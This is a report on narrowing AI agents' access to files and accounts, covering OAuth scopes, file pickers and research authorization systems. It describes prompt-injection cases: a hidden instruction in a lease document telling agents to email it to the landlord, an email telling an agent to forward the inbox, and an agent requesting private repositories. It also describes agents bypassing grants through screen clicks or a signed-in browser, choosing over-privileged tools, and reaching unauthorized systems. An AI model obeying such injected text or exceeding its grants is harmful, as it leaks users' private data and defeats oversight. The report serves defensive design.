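The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a feature called roots, through which the client gives the server a list of relevant folders and files, such as the project the user has open. The documentation describes roots as guidance, and the protocol does not make servers stay inside them, even though they resemble folder permissions. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the specification can't require enforcement because servers run code that the client doesn't control. A well-written server checks each path against the roots to prevent accidental access outside them, but a malicious server can ignore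 them and open any file the operating system allows.

The maintainers of MCP deprecated roots in the July 2026 revision. They can remove the feature from the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026). In their proposal, they explained that few clients or servers used roots, and that roots were less useful because servers could ignore them. They also mentioned a security risk, since a server can learn something about how a person's files are organised from a list of roots.

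Developers should instead specify folders in the server's settings or in individual tool calls. These methods are more explicit, but they don't confine a server either. A tool that looks up files by name needs broad access, as the `cp` command does. Only a sandbox or a restricted account can confine a server that the user doesn't trust.

### How an OAuth grant works

Programs usually get access to online accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without having their password. The program receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to its requests. Each token has one or more scopes, which are labels for the kinds of operation the token allows.

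Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the process for agents. Suppose an agent needs a mail server to find the confirmation of a dental appointment:

1. The client sends the mail server a request without a token. The server refuses with error 401, and should list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client finds out which authorization server issues tokens for the mail server, and obtains an identity there.
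3. The client opens the person's browser at the authorization server. It passes along the scopes it wants and the address of the mail server.
4. The person approves the request.
5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
6. The client exchanges the code for a token. It also sends a secret, which it had sent in scrambled form in step 3, so that someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
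7. The client attaches the token to every request. The mail server checks that the token is valid, was meant for this server, and has the right scope.

The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the client get new access tokens without asking the person again. The grant can therefore last long after the agent has found the appointment.

Ordinary software on the mail server enforces the limit in step 7. A prompt injection might cause the model to try to delete a message, but if the token covers only reading, the server will reject the request.

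### Why "read mail" means all mail

The agent needs one message from the dentist, but Google's scope for reading email, `gmail.readonly`, lets it read every message in the account. The scope specifies an operation (reading) and a kind of data (email), but it can't specify a particular message.

The reason is the same as with Android's manifests. Google wrote its list of scopes before the dentist sent the confirmation, and the agent's developer chose from that list before the person started using the agent. OAuth lets the client specify a "resource" in step 3, but this means a whole server. Specifying it stops a token for the mail server from working at a different server, but doesn't limit the token to particular messages.

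People can sometimes approve part of a request. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* gives the example of an app that asks for email and calendar access, where the user can accept the calendar and refuse the email. Android similarly has separate permissions for images and videos. Partial approval helps a person who wants the agent to handle only their calendar, but someone who wants it to read one email still has to give it access to all of them.

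Google also offers a `gmail.metadata` scope, which lets an agent see details such as senders and subject lines but not the text of messages. Like approximate location, it gives the agent less detail. An agent could see that the dentist has written, but probably not the time of the appointment. Senders and subject lines can still be revealing, and Google classes this scope as "restricted", along with `gmail.readonly`.

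In its setup instructions for agents, Google tells developers to add the `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` scopes for its Gmail MCP server. `gmail.compose` covers sending email as well as drafting it, so an agent with both scopes can read everything in the mailbox and write to anyone.

### Picking a file in Google Drive

Google describes the `drive.readonly` scope as permission to see and download all of a person's Drive files, while the narrower `drive.file` scope covers only the files the person uses with that app. Google recommends `drive.file` and classes it as non-sensitive, but classes `drive.readonly` as restricted.

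Google combines a file picker with the OAuth process so that a person can choose which files to use with an app that has `drive.file`. The developer adds `trigger_onepick=true` to the address that opens in the browser. The person signs in, approves the request and selects a file from their Drive. Google then sends the browser back to the app with the usual code and the file's identifier. The app exchanges the code for a token and uses the identifier to fetch the file.

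This is a powerbox for an online account. The list of files appears on Google's own page, so the agent never sees files the person doesn't select. In the version for desktop and mobile apps, the developer can't combine `drive.file` with any other scope, so the person knows that the request on the screen is for selected files only.

The picker for web apps gives less assurance, because the developer chooses the scopes. Google advises using `drive.file`, which is enough for every view in the picker, but an app with access to the whole Drive can display the same picker. Someone who selects one file might reasonably assume that the app can't open the rest. They would need to have read the earlier consent screen to know whether it can.

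Unlike a photo picker's grant, the `drive.file` grant lasts, so the app can return to a selected file later without asking. It also lets the app edit and delete the file as well as read it. Neither scope exactly fits an agent that only has to read one document, because `drive.readonly` also lets it read every other file and `drive.file` also lets it change the document.

Developers can also filter the picker by file type or file identifier. An agent that already has a link to a document could open the picker showing only that document, which would save the person a search. But Seaborn designed his powerbox so that programs couldn't suggest files, in case a hurried user accepted one that an attacker had chosen. Google's filter creates a milder version of this risk for agents, since a prompt injection could influence which file the agent suggests. The person still has to select the file and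 can see its name first.

Google now asks developers to mark an OAuth client that belongs to an AI agent, and they can't change this setting afterwards. If an app has both an agent and ordinary features, the developer should register a separate client for each. Google can then tell the agent's requests apart from the app's other requests, which could eventually let it apply different rules to agents.

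Google tells developers setting up its own Drive server for MCP to add both `drive.readonly` and `drive.file`. The agent can then read every file in the person's Drive without the person having to choose it in the picker. This makes the server more useful, since it can search for a document the person only half remembers, but it removes the protection that `drive.file` offers by itself.

### Selected files, repositories and pages

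Microsoft lets organisations limit an app to particular files in SharePoint and OneDrive, its services for storing documents. The documentation for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Microsoft's online services, describes three steps. First, an administrator approves a permission such as `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected` for the app. This approval alone gives no access to files, whereas an app with `Files.Read.All` can immediately read every file that permission covers. Second, someone assigns the app a role, such as "read" or "write", on a particular file or folder. Third, the app needs a token that includes the permission.

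This method can give an agent read-only access to one document, which neither of Google's scopes can do. An administrator can withdraw access by removing the app's role on one file, or by revoking the permission, which cuts the app off from every file assigned through it. If the agent works on behalf of a signed-in employee, Microsoft lets it do only what both the employee and the app are allowed to do. An agent that runs without a signed-in user isn't limited by an employee's permissions, so Microsoft considers it a higher risk.

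The weakness is that an employee can't share a file just by clicking on it. Like the CapDesk powerbox, a program that assigns a role on one file must itself have much broader access, in this case at least owner-level access to the whole list or library that contains the file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026) treats assigning these roles as an administrator's job. That works for an agent that processes invoices from the same folder every day, but not when an employee wants to ask an agent about a document this afternoon.

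Microsoft's method also becomes harder to manage as the number of files grows. A file normally inherits its permissions from its folder. Giving an app a role on the file breaks this inheritance, and Microsoft limits how many files can have their own permissions. An administrator can avoid the problem by giving the app a role on the folder instead, but the app then gets access to every file inside it.

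GitHub, where programmers store and share code, lets people limit a "fine-grained" token to selected repositories, each of which usually holds one project. The person creating the token also chooses what it allows, such as reading the code or editing the list of reported bugs. Notion, a service for notes and documents, asks people to select pages when they connect an app, and the app also gets any pages nested inside those. Both resemble granting access to a folder on a phone or computer, and a token for a repository also covers files added later.

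### Rich Authorization Requests

Each of these services invented its own way to go beyond scopes. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell define a general one in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396). They argue that scopes are good enough for a request such as reading someone's profile. But scopes can't express a request to read one directory and write to one file, or to pay a particular shop 45 euros.

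Their standard adds a field called `authorization_details`, which describes the access in a structured form. A request to read one contract might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://drive.example.com/files",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "office-lease-2026"
  }
]
```

The `type` determines which other fields are allowed and what they mean. The authorization server asks the person to approve these details and then issues a token tied to them. The service that stores the contract enforces the limit.

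Developers have to combine the fields carefully, because an entry requests every combination of the actions and data types it lists. If one entry lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", it requests all four combinations. A client that needs only to read contacts and change photos has to send two entries. An agent that generated such requests could easily ask for more access than it needs.

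The standard provides a format, but each service has to define its own types and enforce them. An authorization server must reject any type it doesn't recognise, so the request above works only with services that support its type. There is also no general way to tell whether one request is broader than another, because the meaning of the fields depends on the service.

Agents also face a difficulty because they may connect to services that their developers have never seen. Under RFC 9396, a service can publish the names of the request types it accepts, but the standard gives it no way to describe what each type of request should contain. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, June 2026) proposes a way for clients to look this up, along with a standard error for requests that don't include enough detail. Zehavi works at a bank, and many of the examples in RFC 9396 (Lodderstedt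 et al.) also come from banking. Payments suit this kind of request because they already have an amount and a recipient that a customer can check.

With a picker, the person finds and selects the contract, whereas with a rich request, the agent specifies it and the person approves or refuses. In Yee's terms, this is admonition, although the prompt is much more specific than "allow access to files". The agent also has to know the contract's identifier before it can ask, and it may not be able to find it without access to the drive. Researchers have built systems that work out the necessary access from the person's request, which may help here.

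### Adding scopes later

It's often unclear at the start of a job which permissions an agent will need. MCP therefore lets a client start with few scopes and add others later. In the specification's example, a file server first requires the scope `files:read`. If the client later tries to save a file, the server returns error 403 and lists `files:write`. The client sends the person back to the consent page, then retries. Chrome handles websites' write access to local files similarly.

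Access can grow this way but does not shrink. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should include previously requested scopes in each new request, because the new token might otherwise lack permissions that other tasks need. After a month of varied tasks, an agent's token could cover nearly everything the server offers. For its Android app picker, Google instead tells developers to exclude previously granted scopes, so that the new token covers only `drive.file`.

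The first request can also be too broad. If the server's first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the client asks for every scope in the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, but if a developer lists every scope the server supports, clients will request them all.

Adding scopes later also requires a client that can ask the user for them. In February 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the editor showed an error when a tool needed another scope but offered no way to approve it. The user had to log out completely and start again. This is a single report about one version of the program, but if clients handle these requests badly, developers have a good reason to ask for every scope at the beginning.

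MCP's rules allow a server to limit permission more narrowly than by kind of operation. A server may determine the scopes it needs from the details of a request, and need not publish all of them in advance, so a developer could create a scope for a single file. But the specification does not require this, and the standards it builds on do not include RFC 9396.

Authorization is also optional in MCP, and the OAuth process applies only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that the client runs on the person's computer should get its credentials from its environment, which is a group of settings it receives when it starts. For example, a programmer might put a GitHub token there. The token then determines what the agent can reach, so a token for one repository is much safer than one for all of them.

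### Comparison with phone permissions

On a phone, the operating system enforces most limits because it controls access to the photos, files and location sensor. It can't limit access to a mailbox on a company's server, so a person who connects an agent to several accounts depends on each service to offer narrow permissions and enforce them.

| How the agent gets access | Closest phone mechanism | What enforces the limit |
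|---|---|---|
| The person attaches a file | System picker that returns a copy | Operating system or browser |
| The person tells the agent to stay in a folder | None | Nothing beyond the model's instructions |
| Sandbox around a folder | Folder grant | Operating system |
| Copilot Actions on Windows | Broad storage permission | Windows, through a separate account |
| MCP roots | None | Nothing, unless the server checks |
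| Scope such as `gmail.readonly` | Capability-wide permission | The online service |
| `drive.file` with the picker | System picker with lasting access | Google |
| Microsoft's selected permissions | Partial access, usually set up by an administrator | Microsoft |
| GitHub repositories or Notion pages | Folder grant | GitHub or Notion |
| Rich Authorization Request | Permission prompt for one named item | The online service, if it supports them |

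### Summarizing one contract

Suppose someone has 3,000 files in a cloud drive and wants an agent to summarize their office lease. The lease is in a folder with 39 other files, including letters from a lawyer. The agent needs to read only the lease and doesn't need to change any files.

| Grant | Files the agent can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| `drive` | All 3,000 | Any file |
| `drive.readonly` | All 3,000 | Nothing |
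| `drive.readonly` and `drive.file`, as for Google's MCP server | All 3,000 | Files used with the app, and new files it creates |
| Microsoft's read role on the folder | 40 | Nothing |
| `drive.file`, with the lease picked | The lease | The lease, and new files it creates |
| Microsoft's read role on the lease | The lease | Nothing |
| Rich request to read the lease | The lease | Nothing |
| A copy attached to a chat | The copy | Nothing in the drive |

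With `drive.readonly`, the agent can read 2,999 files that it doesn't need. If the lease contained a prompt injection, perhaps in white text, the attacker could try to use any of them. Microsoft's read role on the folder exposes only 39 unneeded files, but those include the lawyer's letters, which the landlord may most want to see. The number of files is therefore only a rough guide to the risk.

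For a single summary of the lease, attaching a copy is the best choice. The agent gets no access to the drive, and no permission remains afterwards, although the agent's developer may keep the copy. The person has to find and download the lease, which takes perhaps a minute. Attaching works less well if the agent has to watch for changes, because the person would have to attach every new version.

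Picking the lease through `drive.file` would suit that longer task because the agent could read each new version without asking, but it could also edit the lease. The person could reduce this risk by picking a duplicate made in the drive, though the agent would then miss changes to the original. Microsoft's read role avoids the problem if an administrator is willing to set it up. A rich request would also avoid it, but only with a service that has defined a suitable type.

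The lease might also refer to a schedule of charges in a separate file. An agent with `drive.readonly` could look for the schedule and include it in the summary. If the person had picked only the lease, the agent would have to report that the schedule was missing and ask for it. The person could then pick the schedule too, or decide the summary was good enough without it.

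## Setting the scope when the needed items are not known in advance

A picker works because the user already knows which photo or file to send. People often ask an agent to find the items too, for example to collect the receipts for an expense claim or every email about a leaking roof. Nobody has a list of the right items when such a task starts, and the agent can't make one without looking at some that turn out to be irrelevant.

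### Excess and shortfall

An agent's excess is the set of items it can open but does not need for its task, and its shortfall is the set of items it needs but cannot open. In the office lease example, `drive.readonly` gave the agent an excess of 2,999 files. Picking only the lease gave no excess, but it left a shortfall of one file if the summary had to cover the schedule of charges.

*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes access that a task never required from access that an agent keeps after its last use. Any access that remains after the agent finishes the task is excess. A narrower grant prevents unneeded access, and an earlier expiry limits leftover access.

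A task may also have more than one smallest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes tasks for which either of two permissions is enough and neither includes the other. For example, an agent might work out someone's expenses from a dozen emailed receipts or from one card statement. The statement is a single item, but it also lists every other card payment from that month.

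### Twelve receipts among 4,000 messages

Suppose someone with 4,000 messages asks an agent to add up their work expenses from last quarter. The agent needs 12 receipts. A search for "receipt" within those three months returns 40 messages, including 10 of the 12. The other two are booking confirmations that don't contain the word.

| Grant | Messages the agent can read | Excess | Shortfall | Decisions |
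|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole mailbox | 4,000 | 3,988 | 0 | 1 |
| The search results | 40 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Each receipt approved separately | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The search excludes more than 99% of the unneeded messages but misses two receipts. If all unneeded messages were equally sensitive, granting access to the whole mailbox would be better only for someone who considered one missing receipt worse than 1,979 exposed messages. In practice, a few messages are far more sensitive than the rest. For example, an attacker who controls an agent with access to the whole mailbox could request a password reset at another service and have the agent read the link. Limiting the agent to results of a search for "receipt" would prevent it from reading most such messages.

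The ideal result for separate approvals in the table depends on someone having already found the 12 receipts. If the agent asks about each search result, the person makes 40 decisions and still misses two receipts. The agent could choose better candidates from senders and subject lines, but Google's `gmail.metadata` scope would show it those details for all 4,000 messages.

People may also stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, a figure cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026). Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a person who almost always approves could easily approve a request they should have refused.

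### Selecting the items beforehand

The person can search for the receipts and select them in a picker that the mail service runs. No software has to interpret the request, so ambiguous wording can't widen the access granted.

Selecting items beforehand leaves the person doing much of the job. They may also forget a receipt, and the agent won't notice it's missing because it can't see the mailbox. Selecting beforehand suits tasks where reading is the hard part, such as comparing three contracts. It makes less sense when someone wants help because they don't remember where things are.

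### Grants defined by a search or a label

In a search-defined grant, the person or the agent writes a query, the person approves it, and software passes the agent only the matching messages. Google's mail scopes don't support such a limit, so a developer would have to build it into the tool between the agent and the mailbox. That tool would need access to every message, as a picker does.

The grant also has to specify whether it covers new mail. A fixed list of the 40 results doesn't, so it is no use to an agent that files receipts as they arrive. A standing query does, but it lets a stranger get a message to the agent by writing "receipt" in the subject line. The query still limits what an attacker can steal, but it doesn't keep the attacker's text out.

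Labels work like folders. The person, or a rule in the mail program, puts a "Receipts" label on messages, and the agent can read whatever has the label. The person can check the labels and correct them, but until they do, the agent can read messages labelled by mistake and can't read receipts that lack the label.

With either method, missing items may go unnoticed. An agent can report an access error, but a search that misses two receipts produces no error, so the agent adds up the other 10 and gives a total that is too low. It should at least state how many receipts it found and which search it used, so the person has a chance to notice that some are missing.

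### Deriving access from the request

Software could instead work out the necessary access from the person's own words. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth that does this separately for each request. Unlike an ordinary OAuth scope, it can limit a payment to a particular amount and recipient. It works in five steps:

1. The person writes a task and signs it digitally, so the agent can't alter the text.
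2. Every server involved receives the task. A language model on the server translates it into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
3. Ordinary software extracts the call that this server should expect, including any conditions, and turns it into rules. The server never runs the program.
4. When a server returns a value, it signs the value together with a record of where it came from.
5. When the agent makes a call, the server checks it against the rules and the signed values. If the call doesn't match, the server asks the person.

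In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200, so Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi, even though nobody approved or knew that amount in advance. If a prompt injection makes the agent try to send $301, or pay someone called John, Chase asks the user first.

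Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. They also tested it on 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool, or skipping a condition such as a budget limit. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. When the tasks were fully specified, it let all 100 through without asking any questions.

With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to information stored elsewhere, so PAuth prompted the user. For example, one original task was to "check and update" the rent payment, while the researchers' rewritten version gave the new amount, $1,200. An agent can look up such details and propose fuller wording for the user to sign, but the user then has to check it. The 29% prompt rate is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the perfect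 score on the rewritten tasks, because people often ask for help before they know the details.

For each call counted as stopped, PAuth asked the user, who could still approve it. Sharma and colleagues did not test this step with people. They wrote the 634 calls themselves and acknowledge that their tasks favour the system because most are clear and self-contained.

PAuth limits actions more precisely than it limits reading. In one banking task, the agent has to return $10 to a friend. The rules fix the amount and tie the recipient to the matching payment, but the agent finds that payment by fetching the 10 most recent transactions, so it sees up to nine it doesn't need. For the expense claim, the derived program would probably contain a search, which could return unneeded items and miss needed ones, just as a search the person wrote could.

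Users also lose privacy, because every participating server reads the whole request. If someone asks an agent to book a medical appointment and pay the deposit, the bank learns about the appointment. The language model processing is cheap, at $0.002 to $0.038 per task depending on the model, but each server has to pay for it separately.

### Writing a policy for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system that checks an agent's actions without changing the online services. When the user makes a request, a policy generator writes rules for that task based on the request, the tools' documentation and context that the developer trusts. Ordinary software then checks each action the agent proposes against these rules. If the rules forbid an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else or ask the user to confirm.

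The argument for writing new rules for each task is that fixed rules will be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. An agent answering a customer may need to send email outside the company, but one summarizing salaries should not be allowed to. Keeping untrusted text away from the policy generator also prevents a prompt injection in an email from rewriting the rules.

That protection makes the rules harder to write. Anyone can send an email, so a cautious developer would not trust the contents of a mailbox. The generator would then have to decide, without seeing what the messages contain, which ones the agent may read. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that Conseca relies on the generator being safe, and that a hijacked agent could combine actions that each look harmless into something the person never wanted.

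MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, starts from the permissions that services already offer. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, MiniScope arranges OAuth scopes by which ones include others and selects among them with an integer program, an optimization method that here either selects a whole scope or leaves it out. It could choose permission to read email over permission to read and delete it. But if it selects only from existing scopes, the narrowest permission it can choose for the expense claim still covers the whole mailbox.

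The same paper points out that MiniScope does not discuss whether more than one set of scopes can be optimal. If two sets tie, nothing in the program favors the one that reveals less about the person. Microsoft's privilege ratings can have this problem too, since they assign the same level to two permissions that give access to different things.

A simpler approach limits the agent's tools at each step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends having the agent write a complete plan before it reads any outside material. The agent has a calculator while it adds up costs, for example, but gets the email tool only for the step that needs it. This limits when the agent can use each tool but not which messages it reads. The agent also can't list the 12 receipts in its plan, because it writes the plan before searching.

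### Testing whether an action was necessary

Working out what access to give an agent requires a test of what the task needs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. It counts an action as over-privileged if it falls outside what the request allows or the agent could complete the task without it.

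One skill they describe records periods of focused work and charts them. When a person asks for last week's chart, the skill needs to read local records. The skill also includes instructions for the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect network settings and the person's command history.

SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, then generates requests that the skill should be able to handle. It runs each request again with a suspicious action removed. If the result still meets the request, the action was unnecessary. SkillScope can then change the skill so that the action runs only when a request requires it.

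SkillScope achieved an F1 score of 94.53% on 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand, half of them over-privileged. The F1 score combines the share of the tool's warnings that were correct with the share of over-privileged skills it found. SkillScope then flagged 6,590 (9.6%) of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. After it modified a set of skills, over-privileged actions fell by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task the researchers tested.

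The 9.6% is less certain than you would expect from the F1 score. Half of the labelled skills were over-privileged, but the share in the marketplaces seems to be much smaller, so false alarms could make up more of the warnings there. If SkillScope wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills, it would produce more than 3,000 false warnings.

Removing an action and running the task again works for software that many people will use, because someone can do the testing in advance. It would be a poor way to decide which emails to open, because the agent would have to read a message before anyone could tell whether the total was the same without it.

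### Starting narrow and asking for more

An agent could also begin with little access and request more as the job becomes clearer. MCP already lets a client add scopes during a task, but the added scopes accumulate. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose "elastic least privilege", in which extra access expires and counts against the agent's limited budget.

The owner decides what the agent always has and the most it may ever request. A separate ceiling forbids dangerous combinations, such as reading private data and untrusted text in a session that can also send information out. Within those limits, a trusted program grants temporary access and charges for every minute the agent holds it:

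cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w for each extra permission)

Here w is the power of the permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of three properties. It is 1.5 when one of them is present and 3 when two are, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. The factor h starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

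In the paper's example, an agent has to fix a fault in a public code repository. It already reads bug reports that anyone can write, so s is 1.5, and holding permission to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access would open a channel to the outside world, which raises s to 3 and the total for both permissions to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that starts with read access, requests write access when it needs it and gives up both afterwards uses 93 units. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

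They also simulate an attack in which a bug report tells the agent to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute. The ceiling prevents publication, and the budget is too small for a ninth repository. The system then combines the remaining requests into one question for the owner, who can see that an agent summarizing bug reports is requesting 22 more private repositories. By the time the budget runs out, the agent has had access to eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each.

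Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, so the simulation provides little evidence of how well it would work. They also acknowledge that a budget limits exposure but not harm, because an agent can copy a file in seconds.

The budget is a particular problem for search tasks. An agent that opens possible receipts one at a time makes a rapid series of requests for private data, much like the agent under attack. It could stay within its budget by giving up access to each message after reading it, but a hijacked agent could do the same. The owner would have to judge from the request whether the agent had been hijacked. A request for 40 emails for an expense claim would look more plausible than one for 22 repositories for a summary of bug reports.

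### Do agents choose the narrower tool?

If an agent starts with narrow permissions, it also has to recognize when it needs more. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa support their proposal with the finding that 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) reported this finding in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They wrote 544 scenarios in which an agent has six tools. All six can complete the task, but three have more power than necessary. For example, an agent asked about a meeting could use a tool that reads the calendar or one that also opens email and files.

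The first call to each narrower tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three narrower ones. The share of over-privileged cases ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, to less than 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The temporary errors explain much of the result. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. It chose one in 13 more after one narrower tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. The headline figure therefore mostly measures how models react to failure, not which tool they initially prefer.

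Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the same scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*. When they removed the errors for Qwen3-8B, its use of powerful tools fell to 8.1%. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second. The eight models included four of the six that had exceeded 30% in the first study, and only two of those four did so again. The differences between the studies may come from the order of the tools or how the models were run, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

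The second study also tested adding each tool's level of privilege to its description, for example "administer, cost 9/10". For Qwen3.5-397B, these labels cut the rate of over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the model often tried each of the three narrower tools once and then used a powerful one, although a second attempt at any of the three would have worked. Labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege helped more, raising the share of tasks the model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

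General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices in the first study. Yang and colleagues tested two small models after training that made them refuse harmful requests far more often. The rate of over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

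Both studies used simulated tools, and newer models may behave differently. The studies still give a good reason not to let an agent approve its own requests for more access. An agent can mistake a lost connection for a lack of access, and wider access would not fix the connection.

### When a misreading becomes an access decision

The case for deriving access automatically is that it requires little effort from people and the resulting access can be much narrower than today's scopes. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that an agent's permissions should follow from its task, so that an agent fixing a failed test can't also change the system that releases the software. It also argues that explicit constraints, rather than the model's judgement, should determine what an agent can do.

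These two aims conflict because turning a sentence into constraints takes judgement. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clear out last quarter's receipts" might want them archived or deleted. If the user meant archived but the software that derives the access grants permission to delete, the agent can delete the receipts and still pass every later check, because it is following the rules it was given.

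Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which an agent can reduce by telling the user how it interpreted the request. They also argue that a rule mistranslated from a request will nearly always block a legitimate call instead of allowing a bad one, because a bad call would have to match the mistaken rule by chance. This argument is convincing when an attacker wants money sent to a particular account. It is weaker for an honest misunderstanding, since the agent and the server both use language models and may misread the same sentence in the same way. The agent's call would then match the mistaken rule, and the server would not ask the user.

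Attackers may also try to influence the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt could lead to a request for more than the person intended. It recommends judging these systems by how often they refuse legitimate actions and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

A fixed limit can reduce the harm from many of these mistakes. If the person first gives the agent read-only access to last quarter's mail, and the software can only narrow that access, a misreading can't lead to deletion or expose older messages. The software can still select the wrong messages from that quarter. The person could check the narrowed access in one decision if the prompt described it plainly, for example "read 40 messages from July to September that contain 'receipt', until 6 pm today".

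The objection matters less when automatic scoping replaces a broad grant than when it replaces a manual selection. If someone would otherwise connect their whole mailbox, software that can only narrow the grant will reduce unneeded access even when it misreads the request, though it may miss some receipts. Someone who wants three contracts compared can pick them in less than a minute, so automatic scoping would only have the software guess which files they meant.

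## What a narrow grant cannot control once an agent holds it

Someone who picks three contracts for an agent to compare decides which files it needs. On a phone, that choice would mostly be enough to control access, because a person taps the item and the app has no other way into the library. An agent may make the selection itself or have other ways to reach files. The contracts may also contain instructions that the agent follows.

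### Clicks that come from the agent

A picker treats a tap as permission, so Roesner and colleagues designed theirs to accept input only from a physical mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. But some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. If the system accepts this input as the user's, an agent can open a picker, select a file and give itself access. It could approve an OAuth request the same way.

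An operating system can prevent this if it can distinguish the agent's clicks from the person's. It could ignore the agent's clicks in pickers and permission prompts, or show the agent's selection to the person and wait for them to confirm it with a tap. Running the agent under its own account, as Microsoft does with Copilot Actions, should make its clicks easier to identify. Online pickers are harder to protect. Google's servers may not be able to distinguish an agent's click on a file from a person's when both use the same browser, so the browser would have to check.

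These checks protect the picker but not the rest of the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click might log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is under the pointer, whereas a tool for sending email always sends email. A developer can write a rule that allows email to one address, but a rule about screen coordinates does little to limit what the agent does.

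### Other routes to the same file

Unlike a phone app that uses a photo picker, an agent often has several routes to the same data. Suppose a person picks one document through Google's `drive.file` scope, then lets the agent use a browser in which they are signed in to Google. The agent can now open every file in their Drive through the website, even though its token covers only one document. An agent with access to a command line can bypass a narrow grant to local files in the same way.

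The remedy is to close any routes that give the agent wider access than the grant. A sandbox can confine the agent's commands to a folder, and a separate browser profile with no saved logins keeps the agent out of the person's accounts. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) requires every relevant call to pass through the component that checks it. The paper adds that removing a tool from the list an agent sees isn't enough if the agent can still call it.

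Developers also can't rely on an agent to keep to the route they intended. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had reached systems they weren't authorized to use.

### Instructions inside a permitted file

Roesner and colleagues didn't try to protect against harmful content in a selected file. With an agent, that content can include a prompt injection.

The agent can't simply ignore all instructions in the material it reads, because people sometimes want it to follow them. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email called "TODOs for the week". The email tells the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack. One of those messages tells it to forward the inbox to a stranger. The user wants the agent to post the summary but not forward the inbox, but the agent receives both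 instructions as text from an email tool.

More precise requests seem to make prompt injections less likely to succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates these attacks, includes banking tasks that vary in how much they leave the agent to decide. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no added defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the action open, compared with 13.9% when the request was fully specified. But precise requests take more work, and a person may not know the details until the agent has read the file.

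When the user can't be precise, a narrow grant still limits what an injection can expose.

### One document and one email tool

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining in one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Each is common in useful agents, but together they let an attacker tell the agent to find private data and send it to the attacker.

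Suppose someone is about to renegotiate their office lease. Their notes are in one document, which includes the highest rent they would accept and paragraphs pasted from the landlord's last letter. They pick this document for an agent, give the agent an email tool, and ask it to send a summary to their business partner. The agent has only this file and this tool, and it needs both for the task.

The pasted text includes a hidden instruction to email the document to the landlord, addressed to any agent that reads it. If the agent obeys, the landlord learns how much rent to ask for.

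| What the agent can use | What the hidden sentence can achieve |
|---|---|
| The notes, with no way to send anything | A misleading summary |
| The email tool, without the notes | Nothing, because the agent never reads it |
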